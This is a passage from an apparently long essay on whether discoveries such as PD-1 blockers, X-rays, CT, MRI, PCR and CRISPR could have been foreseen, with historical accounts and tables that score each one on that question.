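The FDA (2026) approved daraxonrasib on 26 August 2026 for adults with metastatic pancreatic cancer, in most cases after an earlier treatment. In a trial of 500 patients, those on daraxonrasib lived for a median of 13.2 months, compared with 6.7 months for those on chemotherapy. Wahner (2026), in *Daraxonrasib’s Expanding Reach Signals a New Phase of RAS Inhibition*, reports that tumours shrank substantially in 31.6% of patients on the drug and 11.2% of those on chemotherapy. Severe side effects affected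 43.6% and 57.5% respectively. The European Commission has also approved the drug, according to Kret (2026), in *Daraxonrasib Gains EC Approval in Previously Treated Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer*. Tumours still become resistant, often by reactivating the signals the drug blocks, and companies are now testing drug combinations and earlier treatment.

The experts who called KRAS undruggable were right about the difficulties but wrongly assumed that the known structures showed every place a drug could bind.

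### PD-1: a brake that researchers mistook for a death gene

PD-1 is a protein on the surface of T cells, the immune cells that kill infected and cancerous cells. It restrains T cells, and drugs that block it let them attack tumours. The researchers who found it, in Tasuku Honjo's laboratory at Kyoto University, were not studying cancer. Ishida (2020), who took part in the work, describes it in *PD-1*.

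The group wanted to know how the immune system learns to spare the body's own tissues. Young T cells that would attack the body kill themselves, so the researchers looked for genes that become active as cells die. To exclude genes that only respond when a T cell is stimulated, they compared two very different kinds of dying mouse cell and kept only the genes that both had switched on. In September 1991 they had four pieces of DNA, which all turned out to come from one gene. They named it "programmed death-1".

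*The PD1:PD-L1/2 Pathway from Discovery to Clinical Implementation* notes that making cells produce extra PD-1 did not affect whether they died, so the name "programmed death 1" was wrong. In 1999 the group reported that mice without the gene developed autoimmune disease, which showed that PD-1 restrains the immune system. Two years later, other researchers found the molecules on tumour cells that activate PD-1 and suggested that blocking PD-1 might help the body fight cancer.

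By then this was a fairly natural idea, because the American immunologist James Allison had already shown in mice that blocking another brake, CTLA-4, could treat cancer. Honjo and Nagahiro Minato showed the same for PD-1 about six years later. US regulators approved the PD-1 blocker nivolumab for melanoma in 2014, and Allison and Honjo shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

Honjo has said that his group found PD-1 by coincidence. Ishida partly disagrees, because PD-1 helps T cells tolerate the body's own tissues, which the group wanted to understand. PD-1 does fit that broad aim, but so would many other immune genes. Honjo's description seems closer to the truth, because the specific hypothesis failed and the comparison of dying cells was supposed to filter out genes that respond to T cell stimulation, including PD-1, which T cells produce when they become active.

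### Scoring the cancer drugs

In this table, "goal" means the goal of the research that led to each use. The scores for the KRAS drugs apply to the years just before each approach was developed, and the scores for PD-1 blockers apply to 1991.

| Drug and use | Foreseen goal | Foreseen route | Recognisable in advance | Foreseen use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen mustard | No | No | Partly | No |
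| Cisplatin | No | No | No | No |
| Imatinib for CML | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Imatinib for stromal tumours | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| KRAS G12C drugs | Yes | Partly | Probably not | Yes |
| Daraxonrasib | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| PD-1 blockers | No | No | No | No |

Nitrogen mustard gets a "partly" on the third question because the reports of 1919, 1929 and 1931 all pointed towards a use against cancer. Most doctors would still have been sceptical. Vincent DeVita, a professor at Yale Cancer Center, told HistoryNet that even after the results came out, people "just did not believe you could cure cancer with a drug".

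Imatinib for CML was also only partly foreseen. The cause of the disease was known and the drug was designed to block it, but before the trials, many experts would have expected a kinase blocker to be too toxic.

The PD-1 blockers would seem much more foreseeable if judged from a later starting date. By 2001 researchers had described both the goal and the way to reach it, and Allison's experiments gave them good reason to expect that the approach would work.

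## Medical imaging: accidental X-rays and engineered CT and MRI

How foreseeable medical scanners seem depends on the starting date, as with the PD-1 blockers. Before 1895 doctors could not take pictures of the inside of a living body. X-ray machines then gave them shadow pictures, mainly of bones. Computed tomography (CT), which reached hospitals in the 1970s, combines many X-ray measurements into an image of a slice through the body. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces similar images with magnets and radio waves. X-rays were a surprise, but the inventors of CT and MRI wanted to see inside the body and used physics that other people had discovered for other reasons.

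### Röntgen's glowing screen

In autumn 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist at the University of Würzburg in Germany, was studying cathode rays, which appear when a high voltage drives a current through a glass tube containing almost no air. *W. C. Roentgen and the Discovery of the Roentgen Rays* (Glasser, 1931) describes how, on 8 November, Röntgen covered a tube with black cardboard, darkened the room and switched on the current, and a piece of paper coated with a fluorescent chemical began to glow. The cardboard blocked ordinary and ultraviolet light, and the paper glowed even two metres away, much too far for cathode rays to travel through air.

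Röntgen spent the next several weeks in his laboratory, where he ate and sometimes slept, and told almost nobody what he had seen. Röntgen, in *On a New Kind of Rays*, reported the results of his tests:

- The rays passed through a book of a thousand pages, two packs of cards and thick blocks of wood, but 1.5 mm of lead stopped nearly all of them.
- When he held his hand in front of the screen, the bones cast a clear shadow and the flesh only a faint one.
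- The rays darkened photographic plates, so he could record what he saw.
- A strong magnet did not bend them, although it bends cathode rays.

He described the rays accurately without knowing what they were. He tentatively suggested that they were a new type of vibration in the ether, but physicists later showed that X-rays are the same kind of wave as light, with a much shorter wavelength.

Doctors began using the discovery within weeks. On 1 January 1896, Röntgen sent prints to the physicist Hendrik Lorentz and about half a dozen other scientists (Zonneveld, 2020, *Spectacular rediscovery of the original prints of radiographs Roentgen sent to Lorentz*). By April, McClure's Magazine had reported that doctors in Berlin were photographing fractures and surgeons in Vienna were locating bullets. In London, an X-ray of a paralysed sailor had shown an object in his spine that turned out to be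 a small knife blade. Yet a surgeon at Röntgen's first lecture had warned that the rays would probably be of little use for diagnosing internal disorders.

Glasser denies that the discovery was accidental. He says chance played a part only in Röntgen's glance at the screen, and that everything else came from skill and experience. But Röntgen told the audience at that lecture that he had found "by accident" that the rays went through black paper. Glasser's evidence shows that Röntgen was well prepared, but it doesn't show that he expected the result. Röntgen's laboratory records might have shown what he was trying to do that evening, but they were burned at his request when he died, according to The Scientist.

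Other physicists had produced X-rays without realising it. On 22 February 1890 Arthur Goodspeed, of the University of Pennsylvania, was showing his collection of tubes to a photographer, William Jennings. Two coins were lying on a photographic plate nearby. Penn Today recounts that Jennings developed the plate, found two discs he could not explain, and did not investigate further. Goodspeed remembered the plate only after Röntgen's announcement, and the two men claimed no credit. Glasser names several others who had made similar observations, including William Crookes, after whom the tubes were named. Although nobody could have predicted the discovery, someone else would probably have made it within a few years, because many laboratories owned these tubes.

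### How CT recovers a slice

In an ordinary X-ray picture, everything along the path of the beam overlaps, and soft organs such as the liver and pancreas hardly stand out. A CT scanner measures how much of a thin beam gets through one slice of the body, then repeats this along many lines and from many angles. If the beam enters with intensity *I*₀ and leaves with intensity *I*, then

ln(*I*₀ / *I*) = the total absorption along the line.

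Each bit of tissue lets through a fraction of the beam that reaches it. These fractions multiply along the beam's path, and taking the logarithm turns their product into a sum. The scanner therefore obtains many sums, and a computer uses them to work out the value for each bit of tissue.

Suppose a slice consists of only four squares, with unknown absorptions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

| *a* | *b* |
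|---|---|
| *c* | *d* |

Beams along the rows and columns give four sums:

- Rows: *a* + *b* = 3 and *c* + *d* = 4
- Columns: *a* + *c* = 4 and *b* + *d* = 3

These four sums are not enough to determine the values, because 1, 2, 3 and 1 fit them and so do 2, 1, 2 and 2. A beam along one diagonal adds a fifth sum, *b* + *c* = 5, which is enough to determine them. Adding the first row to the first column gives 2*a* + *b* + *c* = 7, so 2*a* = 2 and *a* = 1. Then *b* = 2, *c* = 3 and *d* = 1. The sum along the other diagonal, *a* + *d* = 2, provides a check.

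A scanner needs so many angles because a useful medical image has thousands of squares. The Austrian mathematician Johann Radon had already solved the general problem in 1917, when he proved that a function can be reconstructed from an infinite set of its projections, which are sums like these taken along lines in every direction. *History of computed tomography* notes that he had no practical application in mind.

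### The inventors who did not know about Radon

Allan Cormack, a physicist in Cape Town, came to the problem through a part-time hospital job in 1956. In *Early Two-Dimensional Reconstruction and Recent Topics Stemming from It*, Cormack (1979) recalls watching staff plan radiation treatments as if the body were the same material throughout. To do better, they would need to measure from outside the body how strongly each part absorbed radiation. He soon realised the same information would help with diagnosis. He assumed someone had solved the mathematics long before, but he could not find a solution, so he worked one out himself over several years.

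In 1963 Cormack tested his method on a disc with an aluminium rim to represent the skull, plastic for soft tissue and two smaller aluminium discs for tumours. An undergraduate helped with the measurements and calculations. The results matched the real disc quite well. Cormack published two papers, in 1963 and 1964, and received "virtually no response". One of the few requests for a copy came from a Swiss centre for avalanche research, where the method might have helped to measure snow.

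Others had similar ideas. The Soviet scientists Semyon Tetelbaum and Boris Korenblum proposed a reconstruction method in 1957, and the American neurologist William Oldendorf received a patent in October 1963 for a device to examine objects hidden behind dense material, according to *History of computed tomography*. Neither proposal led directly to a hospital scanner.

Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British electronics company EMI, built the first CT scanner. According to the Nobel Prize's *Perspectives*, he knew of neither Radon's nor Cormack's work. *Computed Medical Imaging* (Hounsfield, 1979) describes his first machine, which was made from a lathe bed and had a gamma-ray source on one side of the object and a detector on the other. It took 28,000 measurements over nine days to produce one picture. Replacing the gamma-ray source with an X-ray tube cut the time to nine hours.

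Hounsfield had calculated that his method would be about a hundred times as sensitive as ordinary X-rays, but he found no published evidence that soft tissues differed enough in absorption for the extra sensitivity to be useful. An early image of a preserved human brain showed grey and white matter clearly, but the preservative had exaggerated the contrast. His team repeated the test with fresh bullocks' brains, which still showed plenty of detail. They also scanned sections of pig, which decayed and filled with gas bubbles during the scan. The researchers still worried that tumours might not show up.

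They could find out only by scanning patients. *Godfrey Hounsfield* dates the first successful scan to 1 October 1971, at Atkinson Morley Hospital in London, although Hounsfield's lecture says 1972. The patient was a woman with a suspected brain lesion, and the image clearly showed a round cyst. By 1979 about 1,000 hospitals had CT scanners.

Cormack later learned that statisticians had solved the same mathematical problem in 1936, a radio astronomer in 1956 and electron microscopists in 1968. These independent solutions suggest that anyone who had stated the problem clearly could easily have foreseen the route to CT, but the solutions were scattered across fields whose members did not read each other's papers. An imaging machine also needed a computer, because processing tens of thousands of measurements by hand for every patient was impractical. This probably explains much of the delay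 after 1917.

### From nuclear magnetism to MRI

MRI depends on nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which groups led by the physicists Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell observed in solids and liquids in 1946. They were studying atomic nuclei, not looking for a medical instrument. The technique works as follows:

1. The nucleus of a hydrogen atom acts like a tiny magnet. In a magnetic field it wobbles like a spinning top, at a frequency proportional to the strength of the field. At 0.1 tesla, the frequency is about 4.26 million cycles per second (MHz).
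2. A radio pulse at this frequency makes the nuclei wobble in step.
3. After the pulse ends, the nuclei give off a radio signal, which a coil can pick up.
4. The signal fades as the nuclei return to their original state. The time this takes, called the relaxation time, depends on the material around them.

Chemists soon adopted NMR because neighbouring atoms slightly change the field at each nucleus, so the signals contain information about a molecule's structure. They wanted the magnet's field to be as uniform as possible, since any unevenness blurred the signals.

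In 1971 the American doctor Raymond Damadian reported that some rat tumours had longer relaxation times than many normal tissues. This suggested a medical use, but he had measured tissue samples outside the body, and a uniform magnetic field could not have shown where in a patient the signal came from.

Paul Lauterbur, a chemist at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, saw another team repeat this kind of experiment on 2 September 1971. He was there because he was running a nearly bankrupt NMR company for the summer. Lauterbur (2003), in *All Science Is Interdisciplinary*, recalls that he disliked watching the rats being killed and thought the measurements would be more useful if they could be made from outside a living body. Over a hamburger that evening, he realised that an uneven magnetic field could make this possible.

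He proposed adding a gradient, a field that grows steadily stronger from one side of the body to the other. If the field is 0.1 tesla at one point and 0.101 tesla ten centimetres away, hydrogen at the second point gives a signal at about 4.30 MHz instead of 4.26. The frequency therefore gives the position along the gradient, and the strength of the signal at each frequency is the sum of the signals from all the hydrogen at that position, similar to the sums in CT. Turning the gradient to other directions produces more sums, from which a computer can reconstruct the image.

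Lauterbur did not know the mathematics of CT either. He filled small grids with ones and zeros, added them up along the rows, columns and diagonals, and tried to recover the original numbers from the sums by repeated correction. The mathematicians he consulted disagreed about whether this would work, though both sides said the answer was obvious. The method worked when he tried it with pencil and paper, and he later found that someone else had already published it.

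For his first real image, he used two thin tubes of water inside a larger tube of heavy water, whose signal would not interfere. He measured the recorded curves with a ruler, transferred the numbers to punched cards and drew the final image by hand.

### The objections to Lauterbur's method

*Nature* rejected Lauterbur's paper at first. He appealed, added references to cancer, and saw it published in 1973. Dawson (2012), in *Paul Lauterbur*, lists the objections he met:

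- Some scientists said the method broke Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. They may have been thinking of the usual rule that waves cannot show details much smaller than their own length, since radio waves at 4.26 MHz are about 70 metres long. But MRI finds positions from the frequency of the signal, so this rule does not apply.
- Others thought the signals were too weak, or that nobody could build a large enough magnet.
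- Some asked how he would spin the patient, because chemists often spun their samples to even out the field. Spinning was a convenience, not a requirement.

In *From magnetic moments to medical imaging* (2004), Lauterbur told Austin Elliott that reviewers thought his first major grant application sounded crazy, and took it seriously only because his earlier work had been sound. A physicist in his laboratory once brought him a proof that MRI could not work, while he was using it to make images. The organisation that handled the university's patents decided that applying for one would cost more than it could earn.

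These stories come mostly from Lauterbur and his widow, Dawson, and successful inventors may remember their critics better than their supporters. The decision not to apply for a patent is still strong evidence of doubt, because an organisation that expected MRI to work in hospitals would have had every reason to apply. The doubts about magnets were more reasonable than the theoretical objections. Lauterbur had found published designs that looked suitable, but he admits it was not certain then that anyone could build a good enough magnet.

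But the idea was within reach of other experts. Peter Mansfield, a physicist in Nottingham, independently arrived at a similar method through his work on solids. He presented it in 1973 and, according to Lauterbur, was shocked to learn that someone else had a paper on the subject. The two men shared a Nobel Prize in 2003.

### Finding the physics and using it

Engineers who work with known physics can often check an idea before they build anything. Lauterbur used textbook equations to estimate whether a human body would give a strong enough signal, and Hounsfield calculated the sensitivity of his scanner. Theories predicted some later discoveries in physics, but none had predicted X-rays, so nobody in 1894 could have made similar calculations for them. A government that wanted better pictures of broken bones that year would probably have funded better surgery or stronger lamps, not research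 on vacuum tubes.

CT therefore depended on an earlier surprise, the discovery of X-rays, just as fluoxetine depended on antidepressants discovered by accident. MRI differs slightly because physicists had studied nuclear magnetism deliberately and only its medical use was unforeseen. In both cases the inventors had a medical goal and most of the science they needed, but the inventions still took time. Scientists had used NMR for 25 years before Lauterbur's idea, a delay he blamed on "mental barriers" among specialists.

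### Scoring the imaging methods

The scores for CT apply to the 1960s, and those for MRI to 1971.

| Method | Foreseen goal | Foreseen route | Recognisable in advance | Foreseen use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | No | No | No | No |
| CT | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| MRI | Yes | Partly | Probably not | Yes |

X-rays get a "no" on the third question because they seemed barely credible even after Röntgen announced them. *Rectification* notes that the American magazine *Electricity* published a disbelieving editorial on 22 January 1896. CT gets a "partly" because experts could have checked the mathematics but could not have known whether tumours would be visible.

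The method behind MRI was partly foreseen, since Mansfield also arrived at it and researchers had already used gradients for narrower purposes. But many NMR specialists who saw the idea thought it was impossible or useless for medicine. MRI is therefore close to the strong form of an unanticipated solution, even though it required no new physics.

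## Molecular biology tools that came from curiosity: PCR enzymes and CRISPR

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) and CRISPR gene editing, two of the most important tools in biology, grew out of research with other aims, as CT and MRI did. PCR makes billions of copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, so laboratories can detect a virus on a swab or identify a suspect from a trace of blood. CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place so researchers can change it. PCR normally uses an enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium, and CRISPR uses part of a bacterial defence against viruses.

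### A bacterium from Yellowstone

In 1964 Thomas Brock, a microbiologist at Indiana University, stopped at Yellowstone National Park on a long car trip and came across a ranger giving a talk beside a hot pool with algae in it. According to Bates in *Biotechnology sector materializes from Yellowstone hot springs*, Brock was curious about how anything could live there and studied the springs with a three-year National Science Foundation grant. In an article from UW-Madison, Brock recalled wanting a simple system for basic research in microbial ecology.

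Brock and an undergraduate, Hudson Freeze, lowered microscope slides into the springs and found microbes on every one. In 1969 they described a new species, *Thermus aquaticus*, which thrives at 65 to 70°C. According to the Encyclopedia of Life, earlier microbiologists had looked for heat-loving bacteria at 55°C, too cool for many of those Brock found. NASA's *Paving the Way for Astrobiology in Earth's Extremes* (2021) reports that he and Freeze gave their bacterium to a public collection, where the developers of PCR later got it.

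Someone else would probably have supplied a similar microbe, since researchers in Japan isolated a closely related species at almost the same time (Miyazaki 2022, *Complete Genome Sequences of Thermus Strains Isolated from Senami Hot Spring*).

In 1976 Alice Chien and her colleagues purified the bacterium's DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies its DNA. Chien studied this enzyme, now known as Taq, for her master's research, and *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology* says that nobody foresaw how famous it would become. Bates mistakenly credits the work to Cetus, the Californian company that developed PCR, and this error makes the discovery look more purposeful than it was.

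### How PCR works and what Taq added

Kary Mullis, a chemist at Cetus, made short pieces of DNA for his colleagues. By 1983, machines did most of this work, which left him time to think. According to Spahich's *A Not-So-Simple Idea*, Mullis wanted to solve a problem with primers, short pieces of DNA that stick to a matching sequence and give the polymerase a place to start copying. A single primer can stick to several places in human DNA, and the polymerase then copies the wrong regions too.

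On a night drive in April 1983, Mullis thought of adding a second primer at the other end of the target and repeating three steps:

1. Heat the DNA to about 95°C, so that its two strands separate.
2. Cool it, so that the primers attach to either end of the target.
3. Let the polymerase extend each primer into a new strand.

Each cycle can double the target, so *n* cycles could turn one copy into 2ⁿ, or about a million after 20 cycles. In practice, if a fraction *e* of the targets is copied in each cycle, one copy becomes (1 + *e*)ⁿ.

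Mullis used a polymerase from *E. coli*. The heating in each cycle destroyed it, so someone had to add fresh enzyme every time. The enzyme also worked best at 37°C, a temperature at which primers stick to sequences that only roughly match. Henry Erlich, who led the team developing PCR at Cetus, told Spahich that only about 1% of the DNA they made was the intended target.

Taq solved both problems. It survives 95°C and works at about 70°C, when badly matched primers come loose. Saiki and Mullis (1988) brought the two lines of research together in print and compared the enzymes on part of a human gene:

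| Cycles | Copies per original, *E. coli* enzyme | Copies per original, Taq |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 280,000 | 280,000 |
| 25 | 1.1 million | 4.5 million |
| 30 | 2.2 million | 8.9 million |
| 35 | 2.2 million | 17 million |

The enzymes did equally well for 20 cycles, with *e* = 0.87, but after 35 cycles Taq had made nearly eight times as many copies. Taq also made far less unwanted DNA. PCR had worked without Taq, but Taq made it practical because a machine could heat and cool a closed tube without anyone adding more enzyme.

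### Was PCR obvious?

Mullis thought the idea was so simple that someone must have already tried it. Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan (2006), in *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property*, report that he searched the literature and found nothing like it. His first two experiments failed, and most people ignored the poster he presented at a company meeting in June 1984. *Nature* later rejected his paper as technical and unoriginal.

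The chemical company DuPont also said PCR was unoriginal when it challenged the patents in 1989. It cited 1970s work by colleagues of Gobind Khorana at MIT. One of them, Kjell Kleppe, had proposed in 1971 copying a stretch of DNA with two primers and repeating the cycle, adding fresh enzyme each time. The US patent office found the earlier papers too "indefinite and uncertain" to make PCR obvious, and noted that they did not mention exponential copying. In 1991 a jury upheld the patents.

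The jury had to decide whether PCR was legally obvious, but an invention can be legally non-obvious even if an expert has already suggested something close to it. Kleppe's proposal shows that PCR was at least partly foreseeable 12 years before Mullis's drive. The method would have been much less useful in 1971, because a primer has to match a known sequence and scientists knew very few. By about 1980 they had practical ways to read DNA and make primers, as well as the enzyme from the hot spring.

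### From strange repeats to a programmable cutter

CRISPR took longer and involved more people. Lander, in *The Heroes of CRISPR*, traces most of the steps in this table:

| Date | Finding | Aim of the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka report odd repeats in *E. coli* DNA | To study a nearby gene that affects an enzyme |
| 1993–2000 | Francisco Mojica, in Spain, finds such repeats in 20 kinds of microbe | At first, to learn how salt affects a microbe from a salt marsh |
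| 2005 | Mojica and two French groups match the DNA between the repeats to viruses | To explain the repeats, and in one French group to trace plague strains |
| 2007 | Researchers at the food company Danisco and their colleagues show that the system makes bacteria immune to viruses | To understand resistance to viruses that ruin yogurt and cheese cultures |
| 2008 | Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer show that it targets DNA, and suggest using it elsewhere | To find out how the system works |
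| 2011 | Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jörg Vogel report an RNA molecule the system needs | To catalogue the RNA in a disease-causing bacterium |
| 2012 | Two groups program the system to cut chosen DNA in a test tube | To understand the cutting, with gene editing in view |
| 2013 | Groups led by Feng Zhang and George Church report editing human cells | To edit genes |

Mojica had already searched DNA databases for the sequences between the repeats, known as spacers, and found no matches. He tried again in August 2003, when the databases were larger, and one spacer matched a virus that infects many strains of *E. coli* but not the strain he was studying. He went through about 4,500 spacers in a week and found 88 matches. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* reports that 47 of these matched viruses and 10 matched plasmids, small loops of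 DNA that can move between bacteria. Four journals rejected his paper before a fifth published it.

The yogurt researchers tested the idea by exposing bacteria to two viruses. The survivors had added pieces of viral DNA to their own repeats, and bacteria with more of these pieces were more resistant. A few viruses could still infect the resistant bacteria, and these had a single changed DNA letter in the matching sequence.

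The version that researchers use for editing works like this:

1. The bacterium keeps pieces of DNA from past viruses between the repeats.
2. It copies them into short strands of RNA, which act as guides.
3. Each guide, with the helper RNA that Charpentier and Vogel found, attaches to a protein called Cas9.
4. When the guide matches a stretch of DNA next to a certain short sequence, Cas9 cuts both strands.

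To edit a gene, researchers supply Cas9 and a guide that matches about 20 letters of the gene, and Cas9 cuts the gene there. When the cell repairs the cut, it often makes small errors that disable the gene, but it can also copy in a new sequence that the researchers provide. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 20-letter sequences, and the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, so an exact match is unlikely to occur elsewhere by chance. Cas9 can still cut at near matches, so researchers have to check for unintended cuts.

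### A goal that others were already pursuing

By the late 1980s, biologists could swap a gene in mouse cells, but the change worked in only about one cell in a million. In the mid-1990s, they found that cutting the DNA at the right place made such changes far more common. Lander writes that from then on, they knew they needed a reliable way to cut DNA wherever they wanted.

The first general solution was zinc-finger nucleases, artificial proteins with one part that binds to a chosen DNA sequence and another that cuts the DNA. In 2005 the company Sangamo reported using them to correct a disease-causing mutation in human cells, but designing one for each new target was slow and unreliable. TALENs, which followed around 2010, were easier to design but still required a new protein for every target. With CRISPR, researchers can keep the same protein and change only the guide RNA, which is much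 easier to make.

CRISPR was therefore a better way to edit genes, a goal researchers had already set and partly achieved. Their planned approach also drew on unrelated research, since TALENs, an earlier gene-editing tool, use a protein from bacteria that infect plants.

Marraffini and Sontheimer filed a patent application for CRISPR editing in 2008, but they had too little experimental evidence and abandoned it. Experts were still sceptical in September 2012 because human DNA is much longer than a bacterium's and tightly packed inside a nucleus, and because attempts to transfer some other bacterial systems had failed. Zhang submitted his results the following month.

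### Could anyone have planned these tools?

Lander's main lesson is that medical breakthroughs often have "completely unpredictable origins". He was not neutral, since he directed the Broad Institute, which was in a patent dispute over CRISPR (WBUR, 2016), and his article caused a backlash online. But the dispute was mainly about credit for the last steps, and gives little reason to doubt his account of Mojica's work in the 1990s.

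A government that wanted gene editing in 1990 would have had no reason to fund research on salt marshes. In the US grant records discussed earlier, money for one disease also often led to papers on another. Not all of the CRISPR work was driven by curiosity, but the directed research had aims other than gene editing. Danisco was trying to solve a commercial problem, and the French plague study began because the defence ministry feared biological weapons.

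The yogurt researchers who studied CRISPR were looking for an immune system in bacteria, but Ishino was studying a gene and Mojica did not know what the repeats were for. An essay on Edge's *Fundamentally Newsworthy* is therefore only partly right that CRISPR was not a lucky accident because the groups who discovered it were looking for a bacterial immune system.

Another possible explanation for the long gaps is that nobody had connected the necessary facts, which were already in print. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has used CRISPR's delay in an argument about what AI could speed up. This explanation fits PCR better than CRISPR. Kleppe had described most of the PCR method by 1971, Chien had described the enzyme by 1976, and everything essential was available by about 1980.

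For CRISPR, connecting known facts sooner would have saved less of the 26 years between the discovery of the first repeats and the editing of human cells. Mojica's earlier comparisons failed because the matching viral sequences were not yet in the databases. After 2005, researchers still had to show that the system gave immunity and cut DNA, and to find out which parts it needed. The clearest avoidable delays were the 18 months it took Mojica to get his paper published and perhaps some of the four years after Marraffini and Sontheimer suggested using the system for editing.

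### CRISPR treatments

Britain approved the first CRISPR therapy, Casgevy, in November 2023, and the FDA (2023) followed on 8 December. Casgevy treats sickle cell disease, in which faulty haemoglobin deforms red blood cells. Doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them so they make the form of haemoglobin normally found before birth, and return them. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) extended its approval to children aged two and over.

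In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave the first personalised CRISPR treatment to a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. They had designed it for his mutation in about six months, which shows how quickly doctors can now make such a treatment. It used a base editor, a modified form of Cas9 that changes one DNA letter without cutting both strands. Lipid particles delivered the instructions for making the editor to his liver. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed less medicine. One case is not enough to show how well such treatments work in general.

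By late 2026 the field was moving towards treatments that are easier to give or adapt:

- Gardner (2026), in *Beam’s base editing therapy for sickle cell hits goal in pivotal trial*, reports that Beam could apply for US approval as soon as the end of the year.
- Intellia's treatment for hereditary angioedema, a disorder that causes dangerous swelling, reduced attacks by 87% in its final-stage trial. Nexithon Technologies' *The First CRISPR Drug That Edits You From the Inside* (2026) says that US regulators are due to decide on it by 10 March 2027. It would be the first approved CRISPR drug that edits cells inside the body.
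- Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, describes a proposed approval route for therapies that help different groups of patients with the same disease.

### From found to designed editors

Researchers can now design gene-editing proteins in addition to finding them in bacteria. In 2025 a team at the company Profluent reported training an AI model on more than a million natural CRISPR systems and using it to generate new proteins. One of these, OpenCRISPR-1, edited human cells about as well as the standard Cas9, although about 400 of its roughly 1,400 amino acids are different.

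This resembles the history of antidepressants, in which chemists designed new drugs after accidents had shown them what to aim for. The model could learn from natural CRISPR systems only because biologists had discovered them, so this is not evidence that a model could have suggested this way of editing genes before anyone knew about the repeats.

### Scoring the molecular biology tools

The PCR scores apply to the early 1980s, and the CRISPR scores to the years before 2005. For Taq, the first three scores apply to 1985, when the Cetus team needed a heat-stable enzyme, and the last applies to 1976.

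| Tool | Foreseen goal | Foreseen route | Recognisable in advance | Foreseen use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Taq polymerase in PCR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CRISPR gene editing | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| OpenCRISPR-1 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not yet in medical use |

PCR's use counts as "partly" foreseen because Cetus mainly wanted a diagnostic test, but PCR also became a basic tool in almost every biology laboratory. PCR also gets a "partly" on the third question because its chemistry was familiar, but many of Mullis's colleagues doubted it would work.

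CRISPR's usefulness was also partly foreseeable. If a specialist in 2004 had been told about a bacterial protein that cuts any DNA matching its guide RNA, they would have seen why it might be useful but had good reason to doubt that it could work in human cells.

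## Discoveries in physics and astronomy: predicted by theory or found by looking

Nobody predicted CRISPR before biologists found it in bacteria, but physicists and astronomers have sometimes worked out from theory that a planet, particle or wave must exist and then found it. They have also made some of their most important discoveries while looking for something else.

### Discoveries that theorists predicted

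| Discovery | Predicted | Found | Were the finders looking for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 1846 | 1846 | Yes |
| Positron | 1931 | 1932 | No |
| Neutrino | 1930 | 1956 | Yes |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | Yes |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | Yes |

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and John Couch Adams in England independently made similar calculations. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, searched near the position Le Verrier had predicted and found Neptune within one degree of it.

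Le Verrier later applied the same reasoning to Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the calculations. In 1859 he predicted that another planet, which became known as Vulcan, orbited close to the Sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. A count of predicted discoveries includes Neptune but leaves out failed predictions such as Vulcan.

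The positron has the same mass as the electron and the opposite charge. Paul Dirac predicted it in 1931 from an equation that combined quantum mechanics with relativity. Carl Anderson saw its track a year later while studying cosmic rays. He later wrote that he had known of Dirac's theory but that it had played no part in the discovery.

Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino to account for energy that seemed to vanish when some atomic nuclei decay. Neutrinos hardly interact with matter, and in 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls concluded that there was no practical way to observe one. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos in 1956 beside a nuclear reactor, which produces them in enormous numbers. Reactors depend on nuclear fission, so a discovery that had surprised physicists helped them confirm this prediction.

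Einstein predicted gravitational waves but thought they would be too weak to observe (Kellermann 2025, *The 59th Karl Jansky Lecture*). The first evidence came from a pair of orbiting neutron stars that Russell Hulse found in the 1970s during a search for pulsars. He and Joseph Taylor showed that the orbit was changing as the stars lost energy to gravitational waves. In September 2015 the LIGO detectors in the United States, built to detect gravitational waves, recorded them directly.

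### Discoveries that nobody predicted

Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, a few months after Röntgen found X-rays. He suspected that uranium salts gave off similar rays after sunlight made them glow. Cloudy weather interrupted his experiments, so he put the salts and a wrapped photographic plate in a drawer. When he developed the plate anyway, he found a strong image, although the salts had received almost no sunlight.

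In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, the discoverers of fission, bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they had made radium. But the product behaved chemically like barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split. The German chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that a nucleus might break into large pieces, but other scientists ignored her.

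High-temperature superconductivity was an old goal, but the material that achieved it was a surprise. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but the best one known in 1985 worked only within about 23 degrees of absolute zero. Most researchers looked for better ones among metals and alloys. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, reported signs of superconductivity at about 30 degrees above absolute zero in a copper oxide ceramic, a type of material that usually conducts poorly. They had deliberately searched oxides, though few experts would have recommended it.

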